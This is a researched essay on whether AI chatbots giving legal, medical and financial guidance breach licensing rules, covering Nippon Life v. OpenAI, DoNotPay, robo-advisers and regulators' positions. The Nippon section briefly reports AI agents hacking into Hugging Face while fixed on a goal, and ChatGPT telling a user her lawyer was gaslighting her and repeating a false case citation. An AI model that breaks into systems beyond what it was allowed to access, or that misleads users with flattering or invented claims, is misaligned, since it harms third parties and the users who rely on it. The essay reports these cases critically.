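Pennsylvania made a narrower claim in its May 2026 suit against Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. The state alleges that chatbots claimed to be licensed doctors or implied that they had medical credentials, according to AI Productivity's *Pennsylvania Sues AI Company for Chatbots That Claimed to Be Licensed Doctors*. Character.AI has long displayed notices that its characters are not real people and that users should treat what they say as fiction. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a general notice can counteract a specific false statement in the conversation.

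Whether a chatbot falsely claimed to hold a licence is easier to decide than whether personalised advice counts as medicine, because a judge can check the claim against the state's register. Some states have gone further and banned AI therapy. But if Pennsylvania wins, it will only be enforcing much the same rule that OpenAI endorsed in April.

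## Chatbots and the licence to practise law, 2023 to 2026

Every American state allows only licensed people to practise law. Whether these rules apply depends on the activity performed, as in the suits that accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Makers of legal software have fought over these rules since the 1990s, and state legislatures have twice changed the law in their favour.

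### Where information becomes advice

Different bodies enforce the rules against unauthorised practice of law in different states. The attorney general enforces them in New York, mainly the state bar in North Carolina, and a committee appointed by the state's supreme court in Texas. Illinois treats a violation as contempt of court, and many states also make it a crime. Kalish (2026) explains in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that people may represent themselves, but an unlicensed friend may not advise them.

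States define the practice of law broadly. Illinois courts use a 1933 definition, quoted in the insurer Nippon Life's (2026) complaint against OpenAI, that covers court papers, legal documents of all kinds and "all advice to clients" connected with the law. States narrow such definitions by separating legal information, which anyone can publish, from advice about a particular person's situation. In 1967 New York's highest court let a non-lawyer sell a book on avoiding probate, with forms, because he had no personal dealings with his readers. Lewis Kaplan, a federal judge in Manhattan, drew the same distinction in a March 2026 ruling that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reproduces at length. He wrote that a non-profit could publish a guide to the defences available in a debt case, but that its volunteers could not tell a particular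 debtor which ones to use.

A chatbot can cross from legal information into legal advice in the middle of a conversation. If someone asks what a release of claims is, the chatbot will give her information. If she then uploads the release she signed and asks whether she can still sue, the answer will look much more like advice. The software works the same way for both questions. A developer could program its chatbot to refuse the second one, but the same filter would probably turn away a tenant who wants to know how long an eviction notice gives him.

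### Quicken Family Lawyer and LegalZoom

Quicken Family Lawyer was a 1990s program that filled in wills, leases and about a hundred other forms using people's answers to a series of questions. The Texas committee sued its maker, Parsons Technology, and in January 1999 a federal judge banned sales of the program in the state. The judge reasoned that the program did more than a book of blank forms because it adapted each document to the user, and that its disclaimer did not change this. Within months the Texas legislature exempted legal software from the definition of legal practice, provided that the product carries a clear and conspicuous statement that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. An appeals court then lifted the ban.

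Parsons got a more favourable law after it had started selling its software, but there is little sign that it had planned on this. The statute looks more like a quick correction of an unpopular ruling. It could still be very useful to AI developers, because it exempts software that carries a disclaimer, which would count for little under American device law. It is an open question whether Texas legislators meant the exemption to cover a chatbot that answers follow-up questions.

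LegalZoom, which has sold legal documents online since 2001, fits the pattern better. North Carolina's bar told it to stop in 2008, but it kept serving customers there and sued the bar in 2011. It added an antitrust suit in 2015. The US Supreme Court had just held that a licensing board run by members of the profession it regulates can face antitrust claims unless the state actively supervises it, which made the bar's position much riskier. In a settlement that October, LegalZoom agreed to have a North Carolina lawyer review its blank templates and to tell customers that the forms do not replace a lawyer. A 2016 statute applied similar conditions to all such providers and prohibited them from disclaiming liability to their customers.

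LegalZoom relied more on antitrust law than on its customers for leverage, whereas Uber would have asked customers to write to the bar. LegalZoom also accepted a real safeguard, a lawyer's review of its templates. An error in a template affects everyone who uses it, so one careful review protects them all. This safeguard does not transfer well to a chatbot, which writes each document afresh and has no templates to review.

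### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay began in 2015 as a free tool for contesting parking tickets and became a subscription service. According to the Federal Register's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the company called itself "the world's first robot lawyer" and advertised "ironclad" demand letters, contracts and small-claims complaints. In January 2023 its founder, Joshua Browder, announced that a defendant in traffic court would repeat whatever the software told him through an earpiece. Browder cancelled the plan within weeks, saying that state bar prosecutors had threatened him with six months in jail. Barry and Pollman's theory predicts that criminal penalties will deter companies in this way.

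After the threat, DoNotPay dropped the courtroom stunt but kept selling subscriptions. An Illinois law firm sued it for practising without a licence, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm could not show that it had lost any clients. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, had more success with a different theory, charging that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human one and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. In January 2025, the FTC voted 5–0 to approve a final order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay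 settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

Like California's case against Tesla, the FTC's case concerned the company's promises and left the product on sale. No one had to decide whether DoNotPay practised law. The advantage of this approach is that it requires evidence of quality, which a licensing case would not. Its weakness is that a company can avoid it by promising less, and OpenAI has never called ChatGPT a lawyer.

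### OpenAI's terms and ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibit giving tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional. When OpenAI published that wording on 29 October 2025, people posted on social media that ChatGPT would stop giving legal and medical advice. *No, ChatGPT hasn't added a ban on giving legal and health advice* reports that Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health work, replied that this was "not a new change to our terms". PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* describes an archived copy of the policies from March 2025 with the same restriction.

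That matters for Nippon's suit, because the complaint alleges that the earlier terms contained no such prohibition. According to the Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*, Nippon treats the change as evidence of what OpenAI knew. If the restriction is older, Nippon can't use the change to show that OpenAI suddenly recognised a problem. But it could argue instead that OpenAI had recognised the problem before most of the disputed filings.

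OpenAI changed the wording but told Bloomberg Law that it had not changed how its models behave, according to *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, reads the revision as an attempt to limit liability and notes that users can still ask for legal advice. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* calls the prohibition a disclaimer that shifts blame, not a safeguard in the design.

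The clause is also circular. A woman who drafts her own motion needs no licence, so she may not be breaking OpenAI's terms when she asks ChatGPT for help. The terms would prohibit the help only if ChatGPT's answers count as advice that requires a licence, which OpenAI denies.

Nobody seems to have tested chatbots' legal answers on the scale of the mental-health audit by Flathers and colleagues. Nippon's complaint comes closest to a test, with screenshots of ChatGPT drafting a pleading, researching a point of law, analysing it and giving advice. The screenshots show that ChatGPT will do these things, but Nippon picked them for its lawsuit, and they don't show how often ChatGPT refuses or sends people to a lawyer. A proper audit would give several models the same dispute, first in general terms and then with a user's own documents, and record where the answers change.

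### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre settled her claim for long-term disability benefits with Nippon, her employer's insurer, in January 2024. She took a payment and gave up all further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her the settlement made that impossible. According to the complaint, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he was. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion drafted by ChatGPT to reopen the case.

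A judge refused the motion in February 2025, writing that "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". Dela Torre then added Nippon to a second suit and filed dozens more motions and requests. One cited a nonexistent 2013 decision, *Carr v. Gateway*, supposedly from a federal court in South Carolina. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about the case, ChatGPT produced the same false reference and a summary. It had probably garbled the real *Carr v. Gateway*, a 2011 Illinois Supreme Court decision about an arbitration clause. That kind of error is harder for a layperson to catch than a wholly invented name, because a quick search will seem to confirm it.

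Nippon sued OpenAI in Chicago on 4 March 2026. It claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, helped her abuse the courts, and practised law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to So (2026), in *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*.

In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that a program is not a person and that ChatGPT has no legal knowledge or skill, as RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports. It added that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself using a tool, and that the judge in her case could deal with any bad arguments. This last point is strong, because courts can reject frivolous filings, fine the people who make them and restrict further ones without regulating ChatGPT.

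OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT has no legal knowledge is more awkward for the company. In 2023 it advertised that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, and in the motion where it makes this claim, it also calls ChatGPT a research aid that "advances access to justice". Kalish finds these positions hard to reconcile. They do not strictly contradict each other, since a book also has no knowledge and can help people, but unlike ChatGPT, a book does not read a lawyer's letter and tell the client to distrust it.

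Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its tool. To show intent, Nippon has also cited OpenAI's account of how its AI agents hacked into another firm, Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that the agents were "hyperfocused" on a goal and took deliberate steps to reach it. That account does not show that an older chatbot, or OpenAI itself, meant Dela Torre to break a contract.

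Nippon may have chosen the wrong statute for its licensing claim. Kalish points out that Illinois has two. A nineteenth-century statute provides that "no person" may practise without a licence. A 1917 statute prohibits corporations from providing legal services, and is the obvious fit for a company that runs a chatbot. Nippon relied only on the first, so OpenAI can argue that software is not a person. If Nippon loses on that point, the ruling will be little guide to whether a better-drafted complaint could succeed.

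The Stanford essay considers the other two claims more promising because they do not require a court to decide what legal practice is. But according to the complaint, Dela Torre told her lawyer on 3 January 2025 that she wanted to challenge the settlement, several days before she showed ChatGPT his answer. This is a problem for both claims because ChatGPT did not give her the idea, though it may have encouraged her and certainly made filing cheaper.

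As of 9 October 2026 the case was still pending, and OpenAI's motion to dismiss was undecided.

### Whether legal advice is protected speech

A developer could also argue that the First Amendment protects legal advice as speech. How well this argument works depends on the standard a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few rules survive. Under intermediate scrutiny, the interest need only be important, and the rule must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech for its content, and intermediate scrutiny to laws that do not.

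The leading case on legal advice does not involve AI. Upsolve, a non-profit, wants to train people without law degrees, including a New York pastor, to give free advice to people sued by debt collectors. In 2022 a federal judge found that New York's licensing rules probably violated Upsolve's rights and let the programme operate. The Second Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for New York, reversed that decision in September 2025. It agreed that the rules restrict speech but held that they are content-neutral because they target the "purpose, focus, and circumstance" of the advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026).

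Kaplan, who took over the case, then dismissed it. He reasoned that New York lets anyone publish on the law and restricts only individual advice, where people are most likely to rely on a mistake. He added that, under the standard he had to apply, no evidence could show that the licensing requirements were too burdensome. The Institute for Justice (2026), which represents Upsolve, says the ruling conflicts with its victories against other licensing laws. Upsolve has appealed again. In *Amicus Brief*, Ilya Shapiro of the Manhattan Institute argues that New York should have to prove that the advice harms someone.

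The US Supreme Court refused to hear Upsolve's earlier appeal on 30 March 2026. The next day it decided *Chiles v. Salazar*, which helps Upsolve in one respect and hurts it in another. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with clients, had challenged Colorado's ban on licensed counsellors trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court sided with her by eight votes to one. The majority held that professionals' speech has no less protection than anyone else's, and that a state cannot turn talk into conduct by calling it treatment. Justice Jackson dissented because she thought states should be able to regulate treatment even when it consists of words.

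This makes it difficult to defend bar rules by arguing that legal advice is merely conduct. But Colorado lost because its law let counsellors express one view and not the opposite one. The majority distinguished this from licensing laws, which have traditionally dealt with qualifications. In a concurrence, Kagan wrote that a law which restricts content without favouring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". A rule that only lawyers may advise people on their debts does not favour debtors or creditors, so it will probably survive *Chiles*. It is unsettled whether such a rule is neutral about content, since it applies only when the conversation is about law. Cato Institute lawyers put that question to the Supreme Court in support of Upsolve.

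Upsolve is a better plaintiff than OpenAI would be because its volunteers are people with views to express, and they work for free. OpenAI could argue that it speaks through its model or that its users have a right to receive information, but it has told the court in Chicago that ChatGPT predicts likely words and does not know the law. That description will make it awkward for OpenAI to claim ChatGPT's answers as its own opinions. And if Kaplan's distinction between a published guide and individual advice holds, a chatbot that reads a customer's documents is giving individual advice, which is the restricted kind.

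### Firms that asked for permission

Garfield AI, an English firm, recovers unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small-claims court. Its software writes to the debtor, prepares the claim and guides the creditor through the procedure. England's Solicitors Regulation Authority announced in May 2025 that it had authorised Garfield as a law firm. The regulator had asked how the firm would check its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The client must approve each step, and the software does not propose case law, where language models are most likely to invent material. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the software produces, and the firm must carry insurance. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reports that an AI-based firm approved by the regulator, apparently Garfield, won in court.

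Garfield had less reason than an American firm to avoid the regulator. In England anyone may give legal advice for money, and only a short list of "reserved" activities, such as conducting litigation, requires authorisation. A company can therefore sell a legal chatbot without a licence until the software starts to run the case. Dela Torre's conversations with ChatGPT would have raised no obvious licensing problem in England until ChatGPT did more in her lawsuits than help her write.

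Two American states have opened a route of their own. Since 2021 Arizona has licensed "alternative business structures", which are law firms that people other than lawyers can own. LegalZoom, which had fought North Carolina's bar for seven years, got a licence that year, and more than a hundred firms now have one. The reform lets technology investors own a firm, but a lawyer must still supervise compliance and licensed people must still give the advice. It therefore offers little to an AI company that wants to do without lawyers, though one that hires them can gain money and respectability.

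Utah went further in 2020 with a regulatory sandbox, in which the state's supreme court can relax both the ownership rules and the ban on unlicensed practice. Participants report data on their services and on complaints. The office that ran the sandbox counted only about one complaint of harm for every several thousand services. That is encouraging, but complaints are a poor measure of bad advice, because a client who never learns that she had a good defence will not complain. Many of the services also came from lawyers or trained people, so the figure is weak evidence about software working alone. Utah later tightened its entry conditions to favour services for people who cannot afford a lawyer, and participation fell.

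Getting permission first has taken longer than simply launching, and has led to a narrower service. Garfield handles one kind of claim in one country, while ChatGPT will discuss any dispute anywhere. But Garfield can tell customers that they may rely on it as their law firm, which OpenAI's terms rule out for ChatGPT.

### Clients' protection or lawyers' income

The history of licensing shows both motives, protecting clients and limiting competition. Kalish notes that New Hampshire in 1842 and Indiana in 1851 opened legal practice to nearly everyone. Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its supreme court justified the licence as protection for clients against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Later in the century, corporations began to do legal work without lawyers and became serious competitors. The Cato Institute's *Upsolve v. James* argues that established lawyers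 promoted the restrictions to limit competition. Cato opposes most occupational licensing, but North Carolina's bar gave the charge some support by spending years pursuing a seller of blank forms.

In the recent cases, a law firm that had not lost a client sued DoNotPay, and an insurer on the other side of the dispute sued OpenAI. The only action that required money to be returned to the public was brought by a consumer agency, which did not use licensing law. These cases suggest that unauthorised-practice rules are a clumsy way to find clients harmed by bad legal advice. They do not prove that such advice is harmless, because many clients never discover it or cannot afford to sue.

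The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get no help or too little for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Many people sued by debt collectors never respond and lose automatically. For them the alternative to a chatbot is usually no advice, and help filling in a simple form correctly could save them thousands of dollars. A rule that denies them this help seems to protect them only if the chatbot is often wrong.

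The evidence on that is poor and quickly goes out of date. Stanford researchers found in 2024 that general chatbots gave false answers to more than half of a set of specific questions about federal cases, but those models are now several generations old. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database lists over a thousand decisions in which courts dealt with AI-invented material, many of them involving people without lawyers. It includes only errors that someone noticed, not filings that were sound. Two studies that Kalish cites found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by self-represented litigants, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT appeared. If most of those filings were as bad as Dela Torre's, judges would have a far larger problem than the database shows.

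Her case also involves a cost that people arguing for access tend to omit. A weak claim that once took weeks to write now takes minutes, but the other side still has to pay a lawyer to answer it. Nippon can absorb $300,000, but a small landlord or a former spouse could not. Licensing would address this problem only incidentally, because the same software also helps people with good claims. A judge can distinguish weak claims from good ones by reading the filings, and penalties for frivolous filings, unlike a ban on the advice, still let the tenant with the eviction notice ask the software for help.

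A New York bill would let users sue over chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. Nippon does not allege that ChatGPT told Dela Torre it was a lawyer, so on the alleged facts such a rule would not have helped her or the insurer.

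## AI tools and the definition of financial advice, 2023 to 2026

American law lets anyone publish an opinion about shares, but people who sell investment advice generally have to register. A chatbot can cross this line as easily as the one between legal information and legal advice. In finance, unlike in law and medicine, companies that give advice through software have registered with regulators since about 2010, so an AI developer can't plausibly say that the rules don't provide for companies like it.

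### Advisers and publishers

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers any person in the business of advising others, for compensation, on the value of securities such as shares, bonds and funds, or on whether to buy or sell them. The Act counts a company as a person, so OpenAI would gain little here from arguing, as it has in Chicago, that a program is not a person. Advisers must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state unless an exemption applies. They must also disclose conflicts of interest and act in their clients' interest.

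The Act excludes the publisher of any "bona fide" newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The SEC revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an adviser after he was convicted of offences that included misappropriating a client's money, but he went on selling newsletters that recommended particular shares. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the exclusion covered the newsletters, so Lowe did not need to register. MTSU's *Lowe v. Securities and Exchange Commission (1985)* explains that Justice Stevens read the Act as regulating person-to-person advice. A Maine Legislature document quotes the Court's finding that Congress mainly wanted to regulate "personalized investment advice" and did not want to license the press.

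A website does not qualify for the exclusion merely because it has many readers. The Court took "bona fide" to mean disinterested commentary, so someone paid by a company to promote its shares does not qualify. The SEC later brought such a case against Yun Soo Oh Park, who sold stock tips online as "Tokyo Joe". Park argued that his advice was not personalised, but a federal judge refused to dismiss the case in 2000, and Park settled.

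### One customer and four answers

In the European Union, a company needs authorisation to give investment advice, which means making a personal recommendation about a transaction in a particular financial instrument. A recommendation is personal if the company presents it as suitable for the customer or takes her circumstances into account, unless it is issued only to the public.

Britain uses much the same test for most firms that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has authorised. The test for unauthorised companies is wider, and they may be giving regulated advice if they tell an investor whether a particular investment is worth buying, even if they know nothing about her finances.

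Maya, an invented customer, is 34, has $20,000 in savings and owes $6,000 on a credit card at 22% interest. She first asks a chatbot how index funds work, then gives it these figures and asks what she should buy. The table shows how the wording of each definition applies to four things the chatbot might tell her. No court has applied these definitions to a real chatbot's answers.

| The chatbot's answer | United States | European Union | Britain, for a company without authorisation |
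|---|---|---|---|
| Index funds track a market and usually charge low fees | Impersonal, so probably not regulated advice | No recommendation | No advice on a particular investment |
| Pay off your card first | Not advice about securities | Not about a financial instrument | Possibly debt counselling, which has its own licence |
| Keep $8,000 for emergencies and put $6,000 in a global index fund | Probably personal advice about securities | Names only a type of product, so probably not covered | Probably not covered, for the same reason |
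| Put the $6,000 in this particular fund | Personal advice about securities | Personal recommendation | Probably regulated advice |

The most valuable advice for Maya is probably to pay off the card, which would save her $1,320 a year in interest. By comparison, $6,000 in a fund growing at 7% would earn $420. Advice to pay off a card is not about securities, so American adviser law does not cover it.

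The European definition also gives a cautious developer a reason to stop at the third answer, which is less regulated, and leave Maya to choose the fund herself. She could then choose a fund that charges 1% a year instead of one that charges 0.05%. If she invests $6,000 for 30 years at 7% before fees, the higher fee would leave her with about $34,500 instead of about $45,000.

### Why Betterment and Wealthfront registered

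Betterment opened in 2010, and Wealthfront started a similar service the next year. Each asks customers about their goals and finances, invests their money in a mix of low-cost funds, and rebalances the mix automatically. The usual fee is 0.25% of the balance a year, or $50 on $20,000. Journalists called such companies robo-advisers. Betterment and Wealthfront both registered with the SEC.

They had little choice but to register, because a company that trades in a customer's account could hardly call itself a publisher. Registration also suited them. The SEC does not test an adviser's algorithm before it goes on sale, and it generally has 45 days to grant an application or start proceedings to refuse it. Since 2002, a rule has let small online advisers register with the SEC instead of state by state. Registration reassures people who are considering trusting a startup with their savings.

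In the simple model of early entry, cutting the wait for approval from 18 months to 1.5 months reduces the gain from launching without permission from $46 million to $13 million. Launching without permission is then profitable only if the chance of enforcement is below 13%, down from 46%. These are the same invented numbers as before, but they illustrate why a quick licence attracts companies that might avoid a slow one.

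Registration also made the companies easier to police, because the SEC did not first have to establish that software can give advice. In 2018 Wealthfront paid $250,000 to settle SEC charges that it had falsely told clients it would monitor their accounts for trades that could cancel a tax benefit. Such trades had occurred in at least 31% of the accounts enrolled in its tax strategy. Betterment paid $9 million in 2023 over errors in its tax service that had affected more than 25,000 accounts.

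When the SEC revised its rule for online advisers in 2024, it described their service as software-generated advice based on personal information each client supplies. A chatbot that reads a user's financial figures and recommends a fund closely fits that description.

### ChatGPT's link to bank accounts

OpenAI bought Roi, a personal-finance app, in October 2025. In May 2026 it began letting some American subscribers connect ChatGPT to their bank and investment accounts. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), the service works with more than 12,000 financial institutions and can view balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot move money or change an account in any other way. By then, more than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about budgets, investments and financial plans.

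In OpenAI's demonstration, ChatGPT without the link answers a question about saving with general tips, such as cancelling subscriptions. Once linked, it adds up about three months of the user's spending and proposes limits on restaurants, shopping, transport and groceries. Together with a few cancelled subscriptions, these would save about $705 a month. Adviser law does not apply to this personal guidance because it concerns budgeting. The law would become relevant if the user asked which shares to sell, and OpenAI promotes the service for questions about investments.

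OpenAI's announcement describes ChatGPT as "not a replacement for professional financial advice" and does not mention registration as an adviser. The company's general ban on tailored advice that requires a licence also applies. Yet the announcement promotes guidance that is "more personal and complete" because ChatGPT can use information about the user's accounts and goals. That makes the newspaper comparison difficult, because newsletter publishers do not see their readers' bank statements.

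OpenAI could also argue that it is not in the business of investment advice because ChatGPT does many other things. But under SEC staff guidance from 1987, giving specific investment advice more than rarely can be enough to put a company in that business. OpenAI could say that nobody pays it specifically for advice, but the same guidance does not require a separate fee, and only subscribers can use the finance service. These arguments seem weaker than OpenAI's arguments against device law, where the maker's intended use matters more.

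Other companies have registered for at least part of what they sell. Origin, an American budgeting app, introduced an AI adviser in 2025 through a registered company. Robinhood, a broker, manages portfolios through a registered adviser but treats the output of Cortex, its AI assistant, as information rather than a recommendation. American brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a trade. Cortex can explain why a share fell without triggering that duty, though a customer may well sell after reading the explanation.

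### Tests of chatbots' financial answers

OpenAI tested its service on a benchmark it developed with more than 50 finance professionals. The default model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, scored 79 out of 100, and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. The score combines experts' ratings with accuracy, so customers can't tell from it how often the model is wrong. A model could score 79 by giving everyone slightly incomplete answers, or by giving most people excellent answers and a few people ruinous ones.

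An independent test published by the British consumer group Which? in November 2025 had less favourable results. It scored six AI tools on 40 questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel. Perplexity came first with 71%, ChatGPT scored 64%, and Meta AI came last with 55%. One question deliberately gave the annual limit on deposits into a tax-free savings account as £25,000 instead of £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed the error, which could have led a saver to break the tax rules. But the test was small, covered much more than finance and used models that are now out of date. A regulator would need a similar test with a large set of personal investment questions, and nobody seems to have run one.

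### The SEC's proposal and its cases over AI claims

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule about technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. For example, a trading app might learn which notifications make customers trade more often, and the broker earns money on each trade. If the technology put a broker's or adviser's interests ahead of the customer's, the firm would have had to eliminate that conflict or neutralise its effect, not just disclose it. Industry groups objected that the definition of technology was so broad that it could include a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others.

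The rule would not have settled ChatGPT's status, because it covered only companies that were registered or required to be. A similar conflict of interest could still arise at companies the rule did not cover. OpenAI plans, in partnership with Intuit, to let people get a credit-card recommendation and apply for the card inside ChatGPT. If an AI company earned a commission on each approved card, it would have a reason to recommend whichever card paid it the most.

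The SEC has had more success against false claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000. Delphia had falsely said that it used clients' data to make investment predictions, and Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". As in the DoNotPay case, the regulator punished exaggerated claims, and a company can avoid such penalties by promising less.

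### Warnings and targeted support in Europe

European supervisors have mostly relied on warnings. In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority reminded authorised firms that their existing duties to clients apply when they use AI. In March 2025 it warned investors not to rely on public AI tools, which supervisors do not authorise. Neither statement explains when an AI tool's answer becomes a personal recommendation.

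In its March 2026 report on the limits of its remit, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) wrote that people who use general-purpose chatbots "aren't receiving regulated advice". They therefore cannot take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman or claim from the industry's compensation scheme. But the FCA said that a model deployed specifically to give financial advice "likely falls within the perimeter" of what it regulates.

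This position is convenient for AI companies and hard to derive from the law. The British rule depends on the activity performed, but the FCA's distinction depends on what the tool is for. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study of AI commissioned by the FCA's board, stresses that the regime applies to activities, whether the company is a bank, a technology firm "or even a dentist". If a dentist told a patient which fund to buy, the purpose of the surgery would not be a defence. The dentist might fall outside the rules because a single remark is not a business, but a company that answers such questions all day could less easily argue this. Fatchett (2026), of the law firm FS Legal, makes a related objection in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*. Fatchett thinks the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny", but accepts that there are real legal complications.

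The FCA says general chatbots "aren't set up to help consumers with financial advice". That would be hard to say of ChatGPT's finance service, which has linked accounts and its own dashboard, if OpenAI offered it in Britain.

Authorised firms have complained that they are more restricted than the chatbots. Since April 2026, Britain's "targeted support" regime has let them recommend investments to groups of customers with shared characteristics, without the full assessment that individual advice requires. A bank could, for example, suggest a fund to customers in their thirties who have large cash savings and no expensive debts. It could not tailor the suggestion to Maya's mortgage, pension and plans unless it gave her regulated advice, which only about 9% of British consumers get. A chatbot can use those details if she types them in.

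Mills reports that regulated firms see this as regulatory arbitrage. The label does not quite fit, since there is little evidence that AI companies designed their chatbots around British advice rules. Still, the rules do treat regulated firms and AI companies unequally, and chatbots do benefit people who would never pay an adviser. Mills suggests that, if AI becomes more reliable, the FCA might let authorised firms use it to give more individual support. Competition from unregulated chatbots could therefore lead regulators to loosen the rules for banks before tightening them for AI companies.

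### What consumers believe, and what no case has decided

The FCA's approach depends on people knowing that a chatbot's advice is unprotected, and many don't. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 44% of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated. About a third expected compensation or help from the ombudsman if it went wrong. Most, 73%, did know that AI can give false information. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports a separate survey of 5,026 consumers, in which only 40% recognised that someone who took investment advice from a general chatbot would have no formal recourse.

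In October 2026 Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" but set no deadline. She said the FCA's answer was "not simply to expand our remit", according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026). PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) points out that a licensed adviser comes with a duty of care and indemnity cover. Better disclaimers might correct some of the mistaken beliefs about compensation, but they would not give anyone either of those protections.

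No regulator appears to have brought a case that tests whether a general-purpose chatbot gives regulated financial advice. The FCA has published its view, but a British court could disagree with it, and the SEC has not ruled on ChatGPT. The lack of cases suggests that AI companies have so far run little risk by offering financial guidance without registering, but it is poor evidence that the advice is safe. People who cannot complain to the ombudsman do not appear in its statistics, and someone who buys an expensive fund at 34 may not notice the cost until retirement.

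Mills wants the FCA to review general-purpose chatbots within three to six months of July 2026. The review would consider how the advice rules apply to a conversation, and when a general tool is giving advice "by way of business". The FCA could then revise its guidance, ask the government to change the law or leave the boundary where it is. Mills also describes a middle option, in which the Treasury would bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring the company to get full authorisation. According to EconoTimes, the FCA has taken up six of the report's seven recommendations in its current work.

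## AI firms' efforts to change or suspend the rules, 2025 to 2026

AI firms now spend heavily on politics, as Uber and Airbnb did. Many industries do the same, but a firm is a regulatory entrepreneur only if its line of business depends on a change in the law. One way to test this is to ask what the firm would have to stop selling, or could never start selling, if the law stayed as it is and officials enforced it.

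Whether an AI firm's effort to change the rules counts as regulatory entrepreneurship depends on the product. If a state makes OpenAI publish a safety plan, ChatGPT costs a little more to run but stays on sale, so opposing that law is ordinary lobbying. A company whose software renews prescriptions without a doctor cannot operate legally until lawmakers or regulators change or suspend the rules on prescribing. ChatGPT's answers about health, law and money are harder to classify. OpenAI maintains that existing law permits them, so it would need new law only if a court or regulator disagreed.

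### Election money

Most of the AI money in the 2026 congressional elections came through two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. By April 2026, the network had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

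The AI industry has also funded the other side of the argument over state laws. The second network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's support. In February Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related non-profit that, in words quoted by WYSU (2026), opposes federal efforts to "freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has barred the non-profit from spending the gift on elections, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

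AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on advanced AI and was running in a June primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future opposed him, and Public First backed him. Sledge puts their combined spending at $21.3 million, while *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) counts $19 million for Bores and $8 million against. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who promised much the same AI regulation and told both sides he would not take his cues from either of them.

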